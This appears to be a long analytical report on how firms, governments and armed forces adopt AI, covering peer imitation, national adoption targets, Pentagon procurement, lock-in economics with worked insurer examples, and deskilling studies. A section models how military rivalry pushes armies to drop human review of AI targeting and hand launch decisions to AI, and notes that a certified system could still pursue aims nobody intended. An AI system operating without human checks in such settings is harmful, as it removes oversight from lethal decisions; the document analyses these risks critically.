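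The fashion for heavy use has already weakened. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its ranking. Both this article and the Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attribute the change to cost. The companies were cutting waste, not giving up AI. They reacted within months because bills, unlike rare faults, are visible at once.

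### When copying makes sense

Copying can still be a good decision. In the cascade example, an organisation that copies is right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for one that relies on its own trial. Real organisations can also learn more than the model allows by talking to early users about what went wrong and hiring their staff.

Skill with AI may also take time to build. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that productivity at American industrial firms falls after they deploy AI and rises later, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). Suppose an AI project loses $2 million in its first year, while employees learn to use it, and then earns $3 million a year. A survey in the first year would count the project as a failure, but a company that waited for better results would only postpone its own first-year loss. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use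 of ChatGPT, concludes that firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work. Weak profits so far therefore do not prove that companies are following a fashion.

Two experiments show that companies respond to news about their peers. In a European survey, researchers told a random half of the companies how many others had invested in AI, which was usually more than they had thought. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, these companies then planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI, compared with 8.33% in the control group. The effect came from news about companies in the same country.

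Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran a similar experiment in Italy, where 93% of companies underestimated how many competitors had adopted AI or robots. Among companies told the true figures, 44.3% planned to adopt robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% in the control group, the UCLA Anderson Review reported. The information had no significant effect on plans for AI, although a modest effect remains possible. Both experiments measured intentions, which companies may not carry out.

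Harvard's D3 research institute notes that informed companies might have feared falling behind, or might have concluded that a technology so many others had chosen must be useful. Companies in the European survey responded only weakly to foreign companies' adoption, which fits fear of competition, since many firms compete mainly at home. But domestic companies may also be more similar to one another, which would make their choices more informative.

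Other research gives some support to the less flattering explanation. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues studied parents' decisions about AI. Learning about other people's choices barely changed the parents' beliefs about its quality, so the researchers concluded that social pressure was driving adoption. Managers may behave differently from parents, but *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) found something similar among organisations. Uncertainty made them more likely to copy common practices but not more likely to copy practices that had worked well for others. If the same is true of AI, companies will be more likely to copy one another when they understand the technology poorly.

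A better experiment would tell some companies how many of their peers had adopted AI and others what those peers had gained or lost. Researchers would then track each company's actual spending, the content of its employees' queries and its output for several years. Companies that copy to learn should respond more to their peers' results than to the number of adopters, and their own results should improve with practice. Companies that copy for status should respond more to the number of adopters, especially where investors or peers can see what they choose.

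The most useful data in such a study would be on bad experiences. If companies really learn from one another, a peer's failure should discourage adoption as reliably as a success encourages it. But a company has little reason to publicise an AI error that its customers never noticed, so even a careful imitator will probably hear more about the benefits than the risks.

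## Why governments and armed forces adopt early

Several governments have set deadlines for adopting AI that few companies would announce. They have done so even though public bodies such as tax offices don't compete for customers, and so should feel less of the pressure that leads companies to adopt AI before they understand it. In official texts, governments give four main reasons: saving money or making up for missing staff, improving public services, raising the country's standing, and keeping up with a military rival. Evidence of danger is more likely to slow a government that wants savings or better services than one that wants to be first.

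### Four reasons to hurry

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), US budget director Russell Vought told federal agencies to choose AI that gives taxpayers the best value and makes government more efficient. China's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) called for AI agents in jobs that employers struggle to fill and in dangerous workplaces. In 2026, the news site Nextgov reported that the Trump administration hoped AI could make up for staff losses. An agency that tests AI before cutting jobs can keep its staff if the test goes badly, but one that has already lost them may have to either use a doubtful system or let its backlog grow.

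Vought also asked for better public services, and delaying these can hurt people. If AI could cut the wait for a disability benefit from six months to one, every extra month of testing would leave people without money they need. But a serious fault would defeat the purpose, because an agency that wrongly refuses benefits has to hear appeals and repay claimants. Officials who want savings or better services therefore have some reason to wait for evidence.

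A government that wants prestige has less reason to wait. In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would convert half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said it would be the first government in the world to use such agents on a large scale, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In May, the country's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, predicted that early adopters would lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness, while slower governments risked falling further behind, according to the Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026). Only one country can be first, so a government that spends a year studying the risks could lose its chance.

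Fear of a military rival may be the hardest motive to restrain. In the US Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which could mean how well AI systems follow their users' intentions or how well the department's own offices agree. In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). An official who thinks this way may respond to evidence that a powerful system is dangerous by moving faster, for fear that a rival will have one too.

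### Targets and dates

The United States has no target for the share of government work that AI should do, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended giving advanced language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them. In April 2025, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had given large agencies 180 days to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI. He gave all agencies a year to document their safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

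Before an agency uses a new high-impact system, it must test the system and assess its impact. Someone who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If an existing high-impact use doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop it.

The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 advises departments to scan for useful tools, pilot them and then expand the ones that work. It doesn't set a target share, whereas China and the UAE have both set numerical targets.

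| Government | Target | When it assesses risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States (civil agencies) | No share; strategies for removing barriers due by the end of September 2025 | Before each new high-impact use, but after the order to speed up adoption |
| United Kingdom | No share | During pilots, before wider use |
| China | Over 70% "penetration" of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030 | After setting the target, as one of several supporting tasks |
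| UAE | 50% of federal sectors, services and operations by about April 2028 | During the rollout |

The two numerical targets are vaguer than they look. China's covers the whole economy and counts agents together with "smart terminal devices", which include AI-equipped phones, computers and cars. The government has given no guidance on how it will measure penetration, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*. Strong phone sales could bring China closer to 70% even if no office relied on an agent. The State Council was more cautious about government work, asking for "safe, steady, and orderly" progress.

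The UAE announced its 50% target before deciding how to measure it. The Cabinet later told each ministry to form a team to set targets and choose indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. It also approved training for 80,000 employees. The UAE originally promised "autonomous execution and decision-making", but The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that people will keep control of consequential decisions.

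The first four agents, launched in May, are closer to the cautious description. They support staff in procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical help. In June, the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to develop their own agents. By August, it was also planning to use AI in policymaking and strategic forecasting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026). Staff will report a faulty technical-support agent, but a poor forecast might influence policy for years before anyone traces the mistake to the AI.

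A government can responsibly set a target before assessing the risks if it is willing to miss the target should the risks prove too high. A health ministry can aim to vaccinate 90% of children before it has approved every vaccine, then accept a lower rate if one proves unsafe. The UAE has made it harder for ministers to accept a missed target by promising to judge them partly on how fast they carry out its two-year programme. For example, if a system has a 10% chance of a serious failure each year, it has an 81% chance of getting through the programme without one, and the minister who installed it will look successful.

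### How procurement encourages adoption

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which buys goods and services for the US government, announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT for $1. Anthropic matched the price, and Google charged 47 cents. FedScoop (2026) reported that the offers had almost removed the barrier to entry, as they were meant to. According to GSA, its AI deals gave about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools and saved the government $1.4 billion. But a discount saves money only on what the buyer would otherwise have bought at full price, and many agencies might have bought much less.

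The cheap year is over for at least two of the three companies. OpenAI's new deal charges agencies for what they use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic now offers 40% off its usage prices (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal in November after the 47-cent offer expired (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

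An introductory offer can lead an agency to keep an AI service that it would have refused at the normal price. Suppose a service is worth $1.5 million a year to an agency and normally costs $2 million, but the supplier offers the first year for $1. The agency accepts and reorganises its work around the service, so going back would now cost $1 million in retraining. Once the normal price applies, staying costs the agency a net $500,000 a year, while leaving costs $1 million once. Leaving is cheaper over three years, but an agency that plans one year's budget at a time may stay because staying costs less that year.

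The actual deals bind agencies less than this example does. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's has a minimum purchase, so an agency can cut its use at any time, and a monthly bill gives it a reason to ask whether the use is worthwhile. With three competing suppliers, an agency can also replace one with another more easily. GSA officials foresaw part of the problem and, according to MeriTalk, said in 2025 that they were working on how to stop cheap tools from gradually becoming part of agencies' infrastructure. Still, one of them expected the first year's discounts to become "longer term, scalable programs", so GSA never meant the offers as experiments that agencies would abandon.

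Vought's rules let an agency pilot a high-impact system without the usual safeguards if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves it. Where possible, people must be able to opt out. The exemption is reasonable, but the rules don't say how small or short a pilot must be. An agency that keeps extending a pilot may have moved its experienced staff elsewhere by the time it does the full assessment.

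The chief AI officer can also waive safeguards if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency can make that argument more easily once its critical operations run on AI, so dependence on AI can become grounds for a waiver. But the officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

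The same officer is supposed to promote AI. MeriTalk reported that a White House fact sheet described the role as that of "change agents and AI advocates". The conflict isn't entirely new. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the post dates from the Biden administration and that the 2025 rules keep much of the earlier structure. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that a companion memo on purchasing gives agencies some protection by requiring contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks, though agencies still need staff who know what to look for.

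Neither the pilot rules nor the waivers apply to AI in national security systems, which the memo leaves to other policies. Hegseth has gone further in that area, ordering the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release and to make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. In a speech, he said the department would now treat slow testing and security approval as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also required contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over this kind of term before the military began removing Claude. A developer that wants to limit military use of its models now risks losing the contract to a competitor that accepts such terms.

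Future funding for these projects will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and on their "mission impact". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This criticism is slightly unfair, because a system that kept failing should score badly on mission impact. But usage can be measured within a day, while a system's value in combat may not become clear until there is a war, so usage will probably dominate funding decisions in peacetime.

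### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest rollout so far is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth wants it to reach all three million of them. It had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, Graham reported more than two million users in a single week, about two thirds of the workforce. By comparison, about a third of US employees told Gallup in August that they used AI at work at least a few times a week.

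These counts are a poor measure of how much the military depends on AI, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who can't work without it. Some people may also use it only because their superiors insist. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The official considered the tools far from perfect but wanted to force people to learn a new skill. An order like this can help beginners, but it also produces unnecessary use, as happened at the Chinese company that demanded 200 queries a month.

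Another official warned Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". With Claude at home, this official could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil couldn't read the official's email or connect to other software, and the official couldn't build agents with it, although the Pentagon was already training some sailors to do so. By this account, GenAI.mil was still mostly a chatbot in September, and the military could have switched much of it off without much trouble. The next pressure will come from users like this official, because people who see a twelvefold difference in speed will ask for the stronger tools.

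Pentagon officials have used the system to write reports to Congress, according to Hale. This office work poses little direct danger, but Congress relies on such reports to oversee the armed forces. If the AI leaves out a problem and no one notices, the lawmakers who might have acted on it won't hear about it.

### Why one side's speed presses the other to delegate

The pressure to delegate decisions to AI comes from combat, where a slow decision can be fatal. Office software puts little pressure on an enemy. Suppose two armies have mobile missile launchers that need 30 minutes to fire and move away. Each army takes 40 minutes to strike a launcher it has spotted, 25 for analysis and 15 for people to review the decision, so the launchers escape.

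One army then uses AI to cut its analysis to ten minutes. Its strikes now arrive after 25 minutes, in time to destroy the other side's launchers, so the other army adopts AI too. Both keep their 15 minutes of human review. But whichever army drops the review can strike in ten minutes, which may be before the enemy's strike arrives. Its rival then has the same reason to drop the review. Once both have done so, neither is faster than the other and nobody checks the targets.

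The commanders may know that the AI makes mistakes, but they drop human review because they expect to lose more launchers by keeping it than they would through those mistakes. They may be wrong that the enemy has dropped it too, but they can't easily check.

An army can escape this trap by making its forces harder to destroy. If the launchers could move within five minutes, even a strike that arrived in ten minutes would miss them, and neither side would gain by removing the review. The argument also applies only where minutes matter, so it doesn't justify letting AI choose suppliers or approve leave without supervision.

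Hegseth's strategy covers both kinds of work. One of its seven leading projects would develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Annett and Giordano argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the plan to put commercial language models throughout the department changes who has the authority to make decisions.

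The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race would speed up military automation, leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and make states more likely to hand launch decisions to AI. Several governments have given assurances against this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to automate part of the launch decision, and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar.

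They acknowledge that an AI might decide more rationally than a frightened leader, but worry that it could miss things people grasp intuitively, or that an enemy could deceive it. A state also can't measure the quality of its rival's AI the way it can count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win, or strike early for fear of falling behind. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right and leaders believe him, they can take their time adopting AI.

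### What slows governments down

Security certification does delay some launches. In June 2026, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that OpenAI planned to launch in early July. ChatGPT arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The testing may not have caused the whole delay of nearly two months, but it shows that the military was still willing to test a product for longer than 30 days. ChatGPT's approval, known as Impact Level 5, covers sensitive but unclassified information (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). It concerns data protection, so a system could pass and still give bad advice or pursue aims nobody intended.

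In January 2025, the Guardian reported that the UK government had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including tools meant to improve jobcentres and speed up disability payments. Officials had found it hard to make the systems reliable and to test them thoroughly enough for wide use. They could drop the prototypes easily because no claimant or office depended on them yet.

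Courts usually act later. In 2020, a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. In Britain's Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt, the courts acted only after the systems had harmed many people. The best-known US case of 2026 is about whether the government may exclude Anthropic, not about hasty adoption, but it has still affected the pace somewhat. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that after a court rejected a ban on Anthropic's products, the White House gave agencies no clear guidance on using the company's Mythos model, which complicated adoption even as agencies pressed for access.

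Legislatures have more power to act in advance. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains binding provisions that apply alongside Hegseth's order to hurry. Hegseth's board can waive only rules that aren't set by law, so a safeguard in statute is much safer than one the Pentagon adopts for itself.

Audit offices and unions have less direct influence. The UK's National Audit Office found in 2024 that 37% of the 87 public bodies it surveyed had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning uses. Such a survey can alert a legislature but can't stop a project. Old computers may do more to slow adoption. A parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about 28% of central government systems were outdated. Unions can bargain over how employers introduce new technology, but in March 2025 President Trump ordered an end to collective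 bargaining at many federal agencies.

No treaty yet limits how far armed forces can delegate decisions to AI weapons. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Nine days after the Geneva agreement, an internal Pentagon memo set an October 1, 2027 start date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which will unite the department's drone efforts, according to DefenseScoop. If both keep to schedule, the command will have been operating for about a year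 before the experts finish their draft.

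## How an organisation comes to depend on an AI system

An organisation can come to depend on an AI system without anyone deciding that it should. Giving up the system is usually easy at first and becomes harder as people reorganise their work around it.

### From pilot to dependence

An insurer with 100 claims handlers might rent an AI model that ten of them use to draft letters to customers. If the drafts are poor, the insurer can cancel the subscription and the handlers can write their own letters again.

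The drafts turn out well, so engineers connect the model to the insurer's claims records, policies and payment system. Handlers then write prompts, which are standing instructions for how the model should treat a burst pipe or a suspicious invoice. Engineers also build agents that settle small claims on their own.

Some programmers have already reached this stage. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 12% described new kinds of work that centred on directing AI agents and building things for them. Developers also wrote down knowledge they had previously kept in their heads, so that AI could use it. Such notes could make an organisation less dependent on its AI system, since a new employee or another company's model can read them too. But notes written for a model that already knows the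 basics of insurance will probably leave those basics out, so a new employee may struggle to follow them.

Next, engineers build other software that uses the AI's output. The insurer's fraud checks, customer app and forecast of future payouts all rely on the AI's case summaries, so switching off the AI would stop them too.

Meanwhile, handlers leave and the insurer doesn't replace them. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that managers see plausible output from AI and conclude that it has replaced everything their staff could do. They hire fewer people, so fewer juniors learn the work, and the organisation gradually loses the ability to deal with unusual problems. One of Rohde's examples is the software company Salesforce, which reported that AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. The paper contains no new data, and Rohde accepts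 that such examples don't prove that AI replaced workers one for one.

The juniors who remain may also learn less from their senior colleagues. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior programmers said they took their questions to AI first. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a particular piece of code, although they still asked about business rules and the overall design. Thirteen accounts are too few to show how common this is.

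Finally, people forget how to do the work without the system. The insurer's handbook is three years out of date, and the claims handler who knew the exceptions for flood damage has retired.

The table gives invented costs for leaving the system at each stage, in millions of dollars.

| What has happened so far | Cost of moving to another company's model | Cost of withdrawing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten handlers try the model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
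| Engineers connect it to the insurer's data | 1 | 2 |
| Staff build prompts and agents around it | 3 | 4 |
| Other software uses its output | 6 | 10 |
| Many handlers have left | 6 | 22 |
| Nobody remembers the manual procedure | 6 | 30 |

Withdrawing the AI system becomes more expensive the longer the insurer uses it, because the insurer would have to recruit and train people as well as change its software. The cost of switching to another model stops rising once engineers have finished building on the first one.

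### When withdrawal is worth its cost

Suppose the insurer discovers that the AI wrongly refuses some valid claims. Whether it should withdraw the AI depends on four quantities:

- h, the harm the insurer expects from the fault each year
- b, the yearly benefit of using AI rather than the alternative
- T, the number of years the insurer considers
- C(t), the one-off cost of withdrawal after t years of use

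Each year without the AI saves h and gives up b, so the insurer should withdraw only if:

T(h − b) > C(t)

If h = 12, b = 5 and T = 3, withdrawal saves 3 × (12 − 5) = 21. For an insurer that discovers the fault soon after building its agents, withdrawal costs 4, so it withdraws and comes out ahead by 17. If a second insurer gets the same evidence of harm after everyone has forgotten the manual procedure, withdrawal costs 30. Withdrawing would leave it 9 worse off, so it keeps a system it knows to be faulty.

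Dependence therefore raises the amount of harm an organisation will tolerate. With a switching cost of 4, the insurer withdraws if the expected harm is above about 6.3 a year, but with a switching cost of 30, it withdraws only if the expected harm is above 15.

The decision also depends on how far ahead the insurer looks. Over five years, withdrawal would save 35, enough to justify a cost of 30, but a manager who expects to change jobs in three years may not count the last two. If the developer promises to fix the fault within a year, T falls to 1 and withdrawal saves only 7, which would still justify a cost of 4 but not a cost of 10. If the developer then misses its deadline, more handlers will have left by then.

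The insurer counts only the harm it pays for. If customers bear half of the 12 without compensation, h is 6 and withdrawal saves the insurer only 3, so it would keep the system even when withdrawal costs 4.

In practice, the insurer may have cheaper ways to avoid the fault. If the fault is unique to this developer's model, the insurer can switch to another model for 6, avoid 36 in harm over three years and keep the benefits of AI. It could also withdraw AI from refusals alone. Suppose refusals account for 10 of the 12 in yearly harm but only 1 of the 5 in yearly benefit, and that training enough people to decide them would cost 15. Withdrawing AI from refusals would save 3 × (10 − 1) = 27 over three years, which is more than the cost of training, so it is worthwhile even when full withdrawal is not.

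### How chance can decide which technology wins

Chance can leave a whole market with an inferior technology, even if every customer chooses sensibly. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, presents the standard model of this. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more valuable to new customers as more people adopt it. For example, engineers may learn from early use how to make it more reliable.

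Suppose customers are choosing between two technologies, A and B. Before anyone has adopted either, each customer values their favourite at 3 and the other at 0. Each adoption of A then adds 1 to A's value for later customers, and each adoption of B adds 2 to B's. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the first four customers all prefer A. If they do, a fifth customer who prefers B will get 3 from B but 4 from A, and so will choose A. Everyone after that chooses A too. Once 100 customers have adopted A, a new one gets 100 or 103 from it, depending on their preference. If those 100 had adopted B, the new customer would get at least 200 from B.

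The mistake becomes harder to correct as more customers adopt A. After four adoptions, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next customer who naturally prefers B to choose it. After 100 adoptions, the subsidy would have to exceed 97.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an early version of the paper, compares this with cars arriving on an island with no rule about which side of the road to use. Once enough drivers happen to be on one side, the others join them, whether or not it is the better side.

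Arthur's model leaves out some features of the AI market. In the model, nobody owns technology A or B, so no seller can cut its price to win early customers, as AI developers did when they offered their products to US agencies for $1 or less. Customers in the model also can't switch later, whereas an organisation can rent an AI system by the month. In the AI market, chance is therefore less likely to leave every organisation with the same developer.

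The model may be more useful for the choice between AI and human labour. As more insurers adopt AI, software companies design their products for it and fewer people train as claims handlers. An insurer that still prefers human handlers then finds them harder to hire, and the same could happen across an economy.

### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that stories like this are much more common in theory than in practice. In their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguish three situations that other writers often confuse, using the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats as an example.

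| Situation | What would have to be true of VHS |
|---|---|
| An early choice lasts but does no harm | VHS and Beta were equally good |
| An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Beta proved better only after VHS had won |
| People make an error they could have avoided | Buyers could have known that Beta was better, but failed to coordinate |

An error is a market failure only if it was avoidable, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that convincing examples of avoidable errors are very hard to find. They reject the popular belief that Beta was a better videotape format than VHS. They also dispute the most famous example of lock-in, the claim that typists are stuck with a keyboard layout far worse than a known alternative.

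Their main reason is that a large avoidable loss gives people a motive to avoid it. In the example above, a company that owned B could pay the first few customers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. Harmful lock-in therefore requires either an obstacle to such arrangements or a lack of foresight.

They also point out that a company can be right to keep an inferior technology if running it costs less than replacing it. This is true of the insurer with a switching cost of 30, because keeping the faulty AI for three years costs it 21. In an article reproduced by FindLaw, they describe lock-in as being stuck with something worse even though better alternatives are known and switching is not expensive. The insurer isn't locked in by that definition, but only in the broader sense that switching costs keep it with a system it would not choose if it were starting again.

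The insurer might have avoided this position by keeping a small manual team. Suppose the team would have cost an extra 1 a year for four years and held the cost of withdrawal at 10. When the fault appeared, the insurer could have withdrawn and gained 21 − 10 = 11. Spending 4 on the team would have made sense only if the chance of such a fault was above 4/11, or about 36%. An insurer that thought the chance was lower would have been right to let the team go.

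The calculation changes if other people are also at risk. Suppose the fault costs customers a further 12 a year in uncompensated losses. The manual team would then save the customers 36 and the insurer 11, so its combined benefit would justify its cost if the chance of a fault were above about 9%. If the chance is 20%, going without the team is in the insurer's interest but leaves its customers worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is therefore strongest when the organisation that chooses a system also bears the harm, but many of the worst AI failures would hurt other people.

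### Whether people lose skills they stop using

Much of the cost of withdrawing an AI system comes from rebuilding a staff who can do the work, so it depends partly on how quickly people lose a skill once a machine takes over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss, now called deskilling, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where a control system runs the process and a human operator watches it and takes over when the system fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but an experienced operator may have lost skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack this experience. A more reliable control system makes the problem worse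 because it gives operators less practice, so the plants that fail least may need to spend the most on training.

The paper is a short theoretical argument with no experiment of its own. Most of its examples involve physical processes that operators control minute by minute, so it can't show how fast a doctor or an insurance handler would lose their judgement.

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with an average of almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before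 and after the system was introduced.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

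AI may not have caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022. This left the centres with room for other patients, and they performed almost twice as many of the examinations in the study as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may have been tired or short of time. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thought they might only have changed their habits.

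On days when the AI was running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already become worse from using it. A heavier workload or a change in patients could also produce this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identified this study as the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

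A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

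| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but this doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. The group's last phase also came well over a year after its first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some deskilling.

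The two studies may have reached different results because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital could withdraw this kind of AI without much retraining. But the doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies themselves, with AI assisting, so the results provide little evidence about a department in which AI has done the whole job for years.

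### People who never learn the skill

A new worker who has always relied on AI may never have learned the skills that an experienced worker might recover through practice. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

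The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise code written by AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Programmers' scores varied widely with how they used AI. Four who let the assistant do everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

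The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Programmers who need the library for their jobs might catch up later, but Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents than they did with the chat assistant. Their pilot studies also suggest that using AI is already a strong habit. In the first pilot, 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did, despite a stricter warning.

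Longer-term evidence comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case for users on the rosters for two major contests that ban AI. The paper favours the explanation that these contests select people who already use AI to learn rather than to avoid learning, though the ban may instead have given those users a reason to practise properly.

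*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants who asked AI for help did worse after the researchers removed it. They may have learned less because of the help, or they may have asked for it because they were already struggling.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people. Developers have data on enormous numbers of users, but mostly on how they use skills they already have. An insurer has the same difficulty because its records show how many claims it settles, but not how many its staff could settle without AI.

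### Models are easier to replace than people

The main difficulty in giving up most business software is moving to a competitor's product. A company that changes its accounting system, for example, must convert years of records and retrain its staff. A language model is easier to replace because it accepts instructions in ordinary language. The insurer can give its existing prompts and documents to another company's model and compare the answers the same day, and agents can write much of the code that connects the new model to the insurer's data. The change still takes work, because two models may treat the same instruction differently, and the Pentagon has had to rebuild workflows as it moves away from Claude. But this is mostly engineering work, and the insurer can hire engineers or ask the new supplier to help.

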